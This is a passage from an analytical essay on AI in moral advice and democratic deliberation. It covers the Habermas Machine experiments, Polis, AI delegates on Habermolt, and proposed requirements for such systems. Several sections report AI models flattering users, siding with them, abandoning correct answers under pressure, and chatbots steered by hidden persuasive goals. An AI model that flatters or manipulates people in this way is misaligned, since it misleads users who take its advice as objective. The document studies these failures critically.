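The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group in which four people agree and one disagrees scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to about one person switching in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

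Agreement did not change when 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. But in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement, that statement seemed to bring people together about as well as the machine's did. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator propose a shared text, whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

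Rising agreement would be worrying if the machine achieved it by ignoring the minority. To check this, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They used these positions to estimate how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had an estimated weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

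So the minority got slightly more than its share of the text, but opinions moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. That could be fair, since the majority may have had better arguments. The measure is a greater problem, because a statement's position on a line doesn't show whose reasons it contains. A draft could fall halfway between closing the street and keeping it open without mentioning the chemist.

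### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more realistic test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social and economic background. In spring 2023 they discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions online.

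Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions opinion across the whole assembly shifted in one direction. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The evidence was weaker for the shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

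The asylum result would matter in a real assembly, because a minority view became the majority view. But it came from an exploratory analysis, and no comparison assembly ran without the machine. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the proposal as worded, so the test is worth repeating with the wording reversed. The participants also heard no experts and received no briefing, which most assemblies provide before asking people to decide.

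The researchers also checked whether the machine had influenced people's views. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards a proposal did not move towards it significantly more than other groups. The estimated effect was slightly positive but uncertain, so a small influence remains possible.

### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but argues that an AI that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarises Volpe's argument as a conflict between optimising for consensus and deliberation as free communication among people.

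In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's name rests on a misreading of Habermas. Habermas thinks that people who argue sincerely must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but this does not make agreement the purpose of arguing. In 2022 he called consensus "unattainable", and he holds that any decision must stay open to challenge. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about an experiment should be willing to be convinced, but paying them each time they agree would not improve their science.

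Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine's targets and voting rules contain a view of democracy that its designers present as neutral. He describes its idea of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes total agreement. A 2022 predecessor had a rule like that, but the 2024 machine counts rankings. His general point is still right, as the residents' scores show. Daily closure wins if the scores are added up, with 27 points against 24 for the open street and 23 for weekend closure. The open street wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, because nobody scores it below 4. Weekend closure wins under the Schulze method. All three rules are defensible, so choosing between them is a political decision.

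The choice of questions is political too. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 written by the researchers, who then removed some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández argues that the members of a democracy should control its agenda. He concedes that this objection applies more to the experiments than to the machine, which can work on any question a group chooses.

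His most serious criticism is that participants never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always in private, so Ben can endorse a sentence about the chemist without ever meeting Ella. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The experiments don't answer this criticism, because none of them compared the machine with a group of people talking to each other. Private writing does give shy people as much space as confident ones, and nobody has to please the group.

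In a broader criticism, which Zaghouani also summarises, the political scientists Alvaro Oleart and Nicolás Palomo Hernández argue that treating democracy's problems as technical faults takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to government, such as parties and trade unions. If a tenant tells the machine that her rent is too high, it may produce a sentence about affordable housing that her landlord also endorses, whereas a tenants' union could campaign until the council acted. Palomo Hernández says that many of his objections apply to citizens' assemblies in general, and this one does too. A council could also use the machine and still negotiate with the union, but the danger is that it will cite an agreed statement as a reason not to negotiate.

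### The developers' reply

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026), the machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, discuss how it might fit into real politics. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that it is hard to achieve mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation all at once. For example, a referendum includes everyone equally but doesn't require them to deliberate, while a citizens' assembly is equal and deliberative but includes few people.

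They illustrate the problem with slow deliberation using the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates debated a new formula through many rounds of consultation. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

AI could speed up such processes and let far more people take part. The developers suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge these statements in groups of ten, and then merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one text drawn from 1,000 opinions.

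But combining groups in stages can distort the result. Suppose each stage adopted its majority's view. Six people could decide a table's view, six such tables could decide a cluster's, and six such clusters could decide the final statement. The outcome could then be decided by 216 people (6 × 6 × 6), about a fifth of the residents. The machine is supposed to include minority views, so it should do better than this, but a method tested on groups of five may not stay fair at this scale. Its developers also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

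On equality, the developers accept that values enter the design, but argue that an explicit voting rule at least lets people see and change them. A town could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. Prediction errors are harder to see. The model may be less accurate for people who write in a dialect or have trouble expressing themselves, which is like giving some voters a confusing ballot. The developers suggest showing participants the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. Cara, for example, could tell the machine that she would rather keep the street open.

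Zaghouani would go further and let participants challenge individual clauses. Software would estimate an opinion's influence on a clause by regenerating the statement without that opinion and checking what changed. A participant could flag a clause that misrepresented her and ask for alternatives. Facilitators and participants' representatives would also agree beforehand on how to balance endorsement against diversity. This would make the statements easier to contest, but it is so far only a design.

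The machine does not check facts, so it can turn five people's shared mistake into a well-written statement. The developers propose adding an AI that answers factual questions from balanced material or helps people clarify their views before the group begins. They acknowledge that such one-to-one coaching could manipulate people, a risk that the experiments on Socratic dialogue about policy also suggested.

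They answer the objection about consensus by arguing that "common ground" can mean a clear account of the disagreement, which people accept as a basis for further talks or a vote even if they still disagree on the issue. The residents might agree that disabled drivers need access all week, and that they disagree about weekday closures because nobody knows how much trade the shops would lose. Such a statement would leave the conflict open, but the council would know what to find out.

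Clarifying disagreements is a better goal than consensus, but the developers instead trained the machine to write statements that people endorse and rate highly. People may endorse a vague statement more readily than an accurate description of their disagreement. Researchers could test whether the machine clarifies disagreements by asking participants afterwards to explain the other side's reasons. If it does, its groups should explain them better than people who have only read each other's opinions.

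Real decisions would also give people a reason to be insincere. Dev and Ella want the street open and expect weekend closure to win. If both falsely rank daily closure above weekend closure, daily closure beats weekend closure four to one, weekend closure still beats the open street, and the open street still beats daily closure. The Schulze method then eliminates weekend closure and leaves the other two tied. If a coin toss settles the tie, Dev has an even chance of getting the open street, which he scores at 5, or daily closure, which he scores at 2. His expected score is 3.5, compared with the 3 he would have got by being honest. The developers list such tactics among the problems that need more research before anyone uses the machine in politics.

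### Polis and decisions it has influenced

Polis, an online consultation platform older than the Habermas Machine, lets participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Its software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. It doesn't write a group statement. On the high street question, Polis might show one group for closure and one against, with both supporting access for disabled drivers.

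Participants write every sentence on the map, so no model can attribute to them something they didn't say. Polis also reports disagreement as a finding, which avoids much of the objection about forced consensus. Its weakness is that it uses people's votes but not their reasons. Ana and Ben may both agree that the street should close, Ana because of air pollution and Ben because he owns a café, but the software will treat their votes the same way. Someone still has to turn the map into a policy, and that person has some freedom to choose which points to use.

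In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about Uber, and the government later drew on points that opposing groups agreed on when it wrote rules for ride-hailing. Officials also held discussions with Uber and taxi drivers, so it is hard to say how much difference the software made. Researchers have used the Habermas Machine in experiments, where no policy depended on the result, so its statements haven't yet been tested on people angry about losing something because of them.

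### AI representatives

Polis and the Habermas Machine still require people to read, think and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website, launched by researchers in AI cooperation and safety, that removes most of this work through "AI-delegated deliberation". An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals she chooses and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the available group statements and may propose one of its own. The website applies the Schulze method to the rankings to select the current winning statement.

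The user doesn't have to be present or even know that the deliberation is happening. She can edit or withdraw anything her agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one of her agent's recent contributions that another model has rated especially likely to misrepresent her. She can also ask for an interview about a particular topic before her agent takes part.

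When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May 2026, the site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

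Agents with longer notes did not produce more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. This suggests that the opinions partly reflected language models' tendencies on a topic rather than users' views. The evidence is not conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people with similar interests may really agree. A more direct test would be to ask users for their own answer before showing them the agent's.

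If the agents do share a model's opinions, a deliberation among them could produce broad agreement that doesn't exist in any human population. A council that saw 54 residents' agents endorse the same plan might mistake this for strong public support, even though the agreement mostly reflected the model's opinions rather than the residents'.

Better agents could solve that problem. Low and colleagues cite a standard by Jarrett and colleagues under which an agent represents someone well if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if she had taken part. But an agent could meet this standard perfectly and still leave out much of what deliberation is for. If Ana's agent learns from Ella's agent that the closure would cut Ella off from the chemist, it may correctly predict that Ana would change her mind, and change its vote accordingly. Ana herself would still want the street closed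 every day, and when the council announced a compromise, she wouldn't know why her agent had supported it.

AI helps people deliberate as long as they still give their own reasons, consider other people's and can change their minds before the group decides. It can translate a participant's opinion, shorten it or find the best argument against it without taking over any of this. The Habermas Machine is a borderline case, because people think for themselves but encounter others' reasons only in a text the machine has written. On Habermolt, a user who sits for an interview and then reads the other opinions is still deliberating to some extent. If her agent joins using its notes instead, it has replaced her, even if it represents her accurately. Being able to edit its contributions afterwards doesn't change this unless she does so, and a weekly email won't tell her about most of what a busy agent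 contributes.

The case for AI representatives is that most people have no part in most public decisions. A nurse who works nights can't attend council meetings, and it's better for an agent to pass on her view than for it to go unheard. People already let elected representatives deliberate for them, but a councillor can explain her vote, learn from her opponents and lose her seat, and her decisions affect her too. An agent's contribution is closer to a detailed opinion poll, which can be useful to a council as long as nobody presents it as the residents' considered agreement.

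Agents could also help people deliberate instead of doing it for them. The nurse's agent could read 50 open questions, pick the two on which her own views conflict or another resident strongly objects to them, and ask her to spend ten minutes on each. She would miss the other 48, as she does now, but she and her neighbours could learn from each other on those two.

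## What the cases share and what they require of the systems

The nine cases give AI different jobs, and each job has its own standard of success.

| Case | AI's role | Standard of success | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial moral advisor | Adviser | Fit with the user's own values | No tests with users; models can predict some preferences | Serves bad values as well as good ones |
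| Socratic tutor | Tutor | Better reasoning without the tutor | Two large experiments on political opinions | No proven gain in moral reasoning |
| Chatbots and moral judgements | Adviser, sometimes with a hidden goal | Judgements based on good reasons | Randomised experiments | People follow advice with or without reasons |
| Advice in personal conflicts | Adviser | Fair judgement and willingness to make amends | Three preregistered experiments | Takes the user's side |
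| El Salvador's AI tutor | Tutor | Learning, without narrowing pupils' values | Test scores from self-selected pupils | Outsiders can't check what it teaches |
| Risk scores for judges | Adviser | Fewer wrong bail decisions | Randomised trials in two states | No fewer errors in Wisconsin |
| Language models in court | Adviser, possibly decider | Correct law and a fair hearing | Models and judges given the same cases | Invented sources and hidden delegation |
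| Delegated government decisions | Decider in practice | Legitimacy | Court record of the NEH cancellations | Nobody with authority judged each case |
| Habermas Machine | Mediator | Fair deliberation | Experiments with small groups | Participants never answer each other |

In most of these cases, researchers tested something easier to measure than what supporters had promised. The largest experiments on Socratic dialogue measured opinions, El Salvador reported school test scores, and the Habermas Machine's developers measured agreement. Only the bail trials compared real decisions with and without advice and then tracked what happened afterward.

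Every system also depended on unavoidable value judgements, which the people affected could rarely see and so could rarely object to. Someone had to choose the weights for the egg shopper, the cut-off in Dane County's recommendations, the persuasive chatbots' instructions and the voting rule that selects a group statement.

Human checking failed for several reasons. Ramat Gan's officials didn't look up the directive they cited, Michael McDonald noticed ChatGPT's errors but couldn't stop the cancellations, and many users of flattering chatbots took the advice to be objective.

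The cases differ most in how readily people followed the machine's advice. Participants in the trolley experiments followed verdicts given without reasons, while judges in Utah usually demanded cash even when the recommendation based on the score was release. The judges had experience, their own information and a reason to fear mistakes, which may explain the difference, though no experiment has tested this. Too much trust is probably the greater danger for someone consulting a chatbot alone, and too little trust is probably the greater danger for a professional who receives a score she didn't ask for.

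The cases also differ in whom a bad answer harms. A user can delete an AI adviser she dislikes, but some systems affect people who never chose them, such as defendants, grantees, or a brother whose sister asked a chatbot about their quarrel.

These failures suggest six requirements. A system should give stable verdicts, change them in response to reasons but not pressure, disclose its value premises, treat reasonable disagreement fairly, support its user's own reasoning, and give reasons that an affected person can contest. Not every system needs to meet all six. For example, the first doesn't apply to a tutor that gives no verdicts, and a bail formula doesn't have to teach the judge.

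### Stable verdicts

A system's verdict should not change when only the wording of the question changes. Before the first trolley experiment, ChatGPT argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how the researchers worded the question. In court, the same fault could lead to different rulings for two tenants with identical claims because one of them writes better.

Researchers can measure how stable a model's moral verdicts are by rewriting a dilemma without altering the underlying conflict and counting how often the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, testing GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. On a smaller sample, they kept the story the same and changed only how they asked for the verdict.

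| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5 |
| A remark that blames or defends the narrator | 10.8 |
| The narrator's voice, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3 |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8 |
| The place of the instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| The instructions themselves, removed so that the model saw only the story | 55.0 |

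The trivial details had no clear effect. The models gave mixed verdicts on about 8 per cent of disputes even when the researchers submitted an identical text three times. The change of voice had a real effect, but it is harder to interpret because a retelling can alter how the narrator's intentions come across. Moving the instructions changed neither the story nor the task, so the resulting changes in verdict can't be excused in this way. The 55 per cent figure is rough because another model had to infer verdicts from free-form advice.

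Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous disputes. In one, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

Developers have since released newer models, which may be more stable. Longer reasoning alone does not seem to solve the problem, because four models that reason at length before answering still changed about 19 per cent of their verdicts. A more promising approach would be for a system to answer several versions of the question and tell the user when the answers differ. The man with the tea would then learn that his case is close, which is more useful than either verdict.

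### Yielding to reasons, not pressure

A system that never changed its verdict would be perfectly stable but often wrong. The Habermas Machine's second round works only because it revises its statement when participants criticise it. Flattering chatbots give way too easily, siding with users who have given them no good reason to.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models can tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. They gave nine models two-option questions on facts and on morality, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. They divided the rate at which models corrected wrong answers by the rate at which models abandoned right ones. A ratio well above 1 means a model yields mostly when it should.

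On factual questions, the ratio averaged 1.58. On moral questions it averaged 1.04, because models corrected 36.8 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1 per cent of their right ones. Telling the models to judge independently cut both rates to about 17 per cent, so they changed their answers less often but were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are insensitive to whether moral pressure pushes them towards the right answer or the wrong one, but their data can't support this. Before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's moral answer only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose a model guesses on moral questions and gives in to supposed experts 37 per cent of the time. It will give in at about that rate whether its guess was correct or incorrect, so the ratio of the two rates will be about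 1, whether or not the model could recognise good advice on a question it understood.

The more reliable finding is that the models changed more than a third of their moral answers under the strongest pressure, without being given an argument. Even the newest model tested is well behind current ones. A better test would use questions the models answer well and follow each answer with either a sound objection or an equally confident but empty one. A good adviser would change its answer much more often after the sound objection.

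### Disclosed value premises

The egg shopper needed to know how many points of animal welfare her adviser would trade for a point of pay. Fox's question to ChatGPT didn't even include a definition of DEI. To check whether a disclosure is adequate, testers can give outsiders the stated premises and a set of new cases, then ask them to predict the system's answers. If the outsiders can't predict the answers, the disclosure is missing something important.

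Measuring accuracy can't replace this test. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models follow different organisations' policies and finds that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how faithfully they applied the organisation's values. For example, two programs might each reproduce 80 per cent of a council's past housing decisions, one by ranking applicants by need and the other by how long they have waited. The council would discover the difference only when a family in urgent need had applied recently, because the second program would give that family low priority.

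Some developers publish the values they want their models to have. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that Claude should be honest, avoid flattery, offer balanced perspectives and protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users. Outsiders can use these documents to challenge a company's aims and compare them with what its models do. Models can fall short of such aims, and Anthropic found flattery in its own tests of earlier versions of Claude.

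### Fair treatment of reasonable disagreement

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for efforts to make AI respect the variety of human values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want to close the high street to cars and 40 per cent want to keep it open. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable, would explain both positions in one answer. A model with steerable pluralism would argue from whichever position its user or operator chose. A model with distributional pluralism would favour closure about 600 times if 1,000 people asked for its opinion.

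Each form has a weakness. With an Overton model, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers at least state whose judgements they use as the reference, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, so the artificial moral advisor is steerable, and the bigoted landlord shows how steering can go wrong. A distributional model may represent the town well while each resident sees only one side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a system can cover the full range of views across its users and still abandon a view as soon as one user objects to it.

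Tests suggest that models cover too few views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans whether models' answers represented their views. On a scale where 1 means an answer covers every view, eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match people's moral judgements when most people agree, but rely on a narrower set of values than people do when opinion is divided. People are most likely to want advice on those divided questions.

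Covering every view can make an answer long and unpopular, so Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a different standard. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer that the two sides approve of most equally.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. When it was told to write a short paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. Answers that argued only for the rater's own side scored about 0.75, so people rated balanced answers only slightly lower. Stray and colleagues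 note that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also run neutrality tests, but that these cover only the American left–right divide and don't include public ratings of the answers.

### Support for the user's own reasoning

The test of a chatbot, as of a Socratic tutor, is how well its users handle a new dilemma weeks later, without help. No current chatbot has clearly passed such a test on moral questions, and the available evidence covers only how chatbots reply.

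Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, sent four models 690 simulated user questions about who was wrong in a minor quarrel. None of the models declined to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65 per cent of its replies, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often gave perspectives and suggestions without a verdict.

Holding back a verdict doesn't necessarily make the user think. Advice such as "Try having a gentle conversation" leaves the daughter as unsure as before about whether she has treated her brother unfairly. It can also be a polite way to avoid criticising her. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38 per cent of cases when asked to judge, but in only 9 per cent when given only the story, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

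A chatbot would often be more useful if it asked for the missing facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) include recognising gaps in information among their five dimensions of moral competence, and they criticise earlier tests for using stories that already highlight everything relevant. A chatbot that asked the daughter what her brother had said would help her more than one that judged him without knowing this.

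### Reasons that an affected person can contest

A reason is worth contesting only if it is true and the decision depends on it. The filmmaker whose grant DOGE cancelled received a letter that didn't mention the label ChatGPT had given her film. The Ramat Gan parent received reasons, but they cited law that didn't exist.

Testers can check this dependence by changing the fact that a reason cites. Suppose a program refuses a child school transport, and the stated reason is that she lives 1.8 kilometres from school, below the 2-kilometre minimum. If it still refuses when the tester enters 2.2 kilometres, the distance was not the real reason, and the parents would waste their appeal by contesting it.

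Language models' explanations are an unreliable guide to how they reach their answers. Kim and Flanigan examined the written reasoning in 500 cases where a model had abandoned a right answer under pressure. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right answer about 35 per cent of the time, but the model still gave the wrong one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explanations changed along with the verdicts, and they treat the explanations as justifications added to a verdict rather than evidence of how the model reached it.

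A simple formula is easier to check than a language model, because a lawyer can recalculate a bail score by hand. When an agency uses a language model, an official should therefore write the reasons for the decision herself and be ready to defend them without mentioning the model.

### Moral competence

A system could pass many of these tests without understanding anything about morality. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, a paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, does not believe current systems are competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

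*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three problems that the *Nature* paper raises for testing. A model may reproduce discussions from its training text instead of reasoning. Moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of which matter only in certain contexts, as when a lie protects a surprise party. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them. The researchers recommend new questions that models can't have seen, with details changed one at a time. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) similarly checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after a change that shouldn't matter. This avoids using one model's moral judgement to mark another's.

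Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend a more favourable view. In an earlier test, philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models' essays covered only some of them. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for their essays. Zhu and Lazar also found that the lists contained many relevant points the philosophers had left out.

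This is good evidence that the earlier test underestimated what models know, but weaker evidence that they are competent, because much smaller models did almost as well. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86 per cent of the points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its essays scored 54 per cent and Gemini's scored 72. A long list of standard considerations will probably include most of what a philosopher would mention, even if the model can't tell which ones should decide the case.

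How much this matters depends on the system's role. A Socratic tutor can do much of its job by raising considerations the user has overlooked, because the user weighs them herself. A model that decides a tenant's claim has to weigh the considerations itself.

### When the requirements conflict

Neutrality can conflict with moral commitments. In Stray and colleagues' study, conservatives approved of the balanced answers on abortion 26 per cent less than of answers on their own side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on public funding for private schooling because "there are not two sides of this coin". Most people would make the same complaint about some issue. In 1850, an answer on slavery written to win equal approval from both sides would have given slaveholders half the space, and a survey of voters would have left out enslaved people. A system therefore needs some fixed commitments,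 such as the equal worth of persons. Its developer has to disclose them, because deciding which commitments to fix and which questions to leave open is itself a value judgement.

Tailoring an answer to a user can conflict with correcting her. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer of the views people hold once a user reveals her belief. Sometimes she needs a narrower answer. If the daughter says she is a Catholic, advice that draws on Catholic teaching about duties to parents respects her values. If she says her brother is lazy, a system that bases its advice on that claim only flatters her. Designers could tell a system to adapt to a user's values but to treat her claims about facts and other people as open to question. Her values and her claims are hard to separate when she says her brother "doesn't care about family",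 which is both a value judgement and a claim about him.

Consistency can conflict with openness to revision. Suppose a court's model rejects the cases of 300 tenants who missed a deadline while in hospital, and the 301st tenant argues convincingly that illness is a good reason for delay. Accepting the argument would mean treating like cases differently, but rejecting it would repeat a known mistake. Courts already face this problem when they overrule a precedent. A court can announce the change, explain it and decide whether the first 300 tenants may reopen their cases, which a model can't do alone.

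### What institutions have to provide

Some requirements apply to the school, court or agency that uses a system, and no improvement in the model can satisfy them.

Independent evaluation should come before wide use. El Salvador and Albania both went ahead without it. Evaluators should test the finished product, not just the model inside it, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the same model can reach different verdicts when only the position of its instructions changes.

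A named person should answer for each decision and have the power and time to change it. McDonald lacked the power, and Vos's judge, with 1,000 recommendations to review, would lack the time. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take her 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If her institution allows only two days, it has in effect decided to leave most of them unchecked.

Relying on more than one supplier makes it less likely that a single company's slant or error will reach everyone. Comparing the models' verdicts also reveals doubtful cases. Pairs of models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed on about 71 per cent of verdicts, so an agency that ran two models could send the cases where they disagreed, about 29 per cent, to a person. But suppliers can share a slant. Four of the five models that Stray and colleagues tested gave ordinary answers that liberals liked better than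 conservatives did, so an agency that picked two of the five at random would have a 60 per cent chance of getting a pair with this lean.

An institution needs to be able to stop using an AI system. A contract can give it the legal right to do so, but that right is of little use if the staff who used to do the work have left or forgotten how. A council that uses AI to decide who gets school transport could switch it off for one week a year to check whether its officials can still make those decisions.
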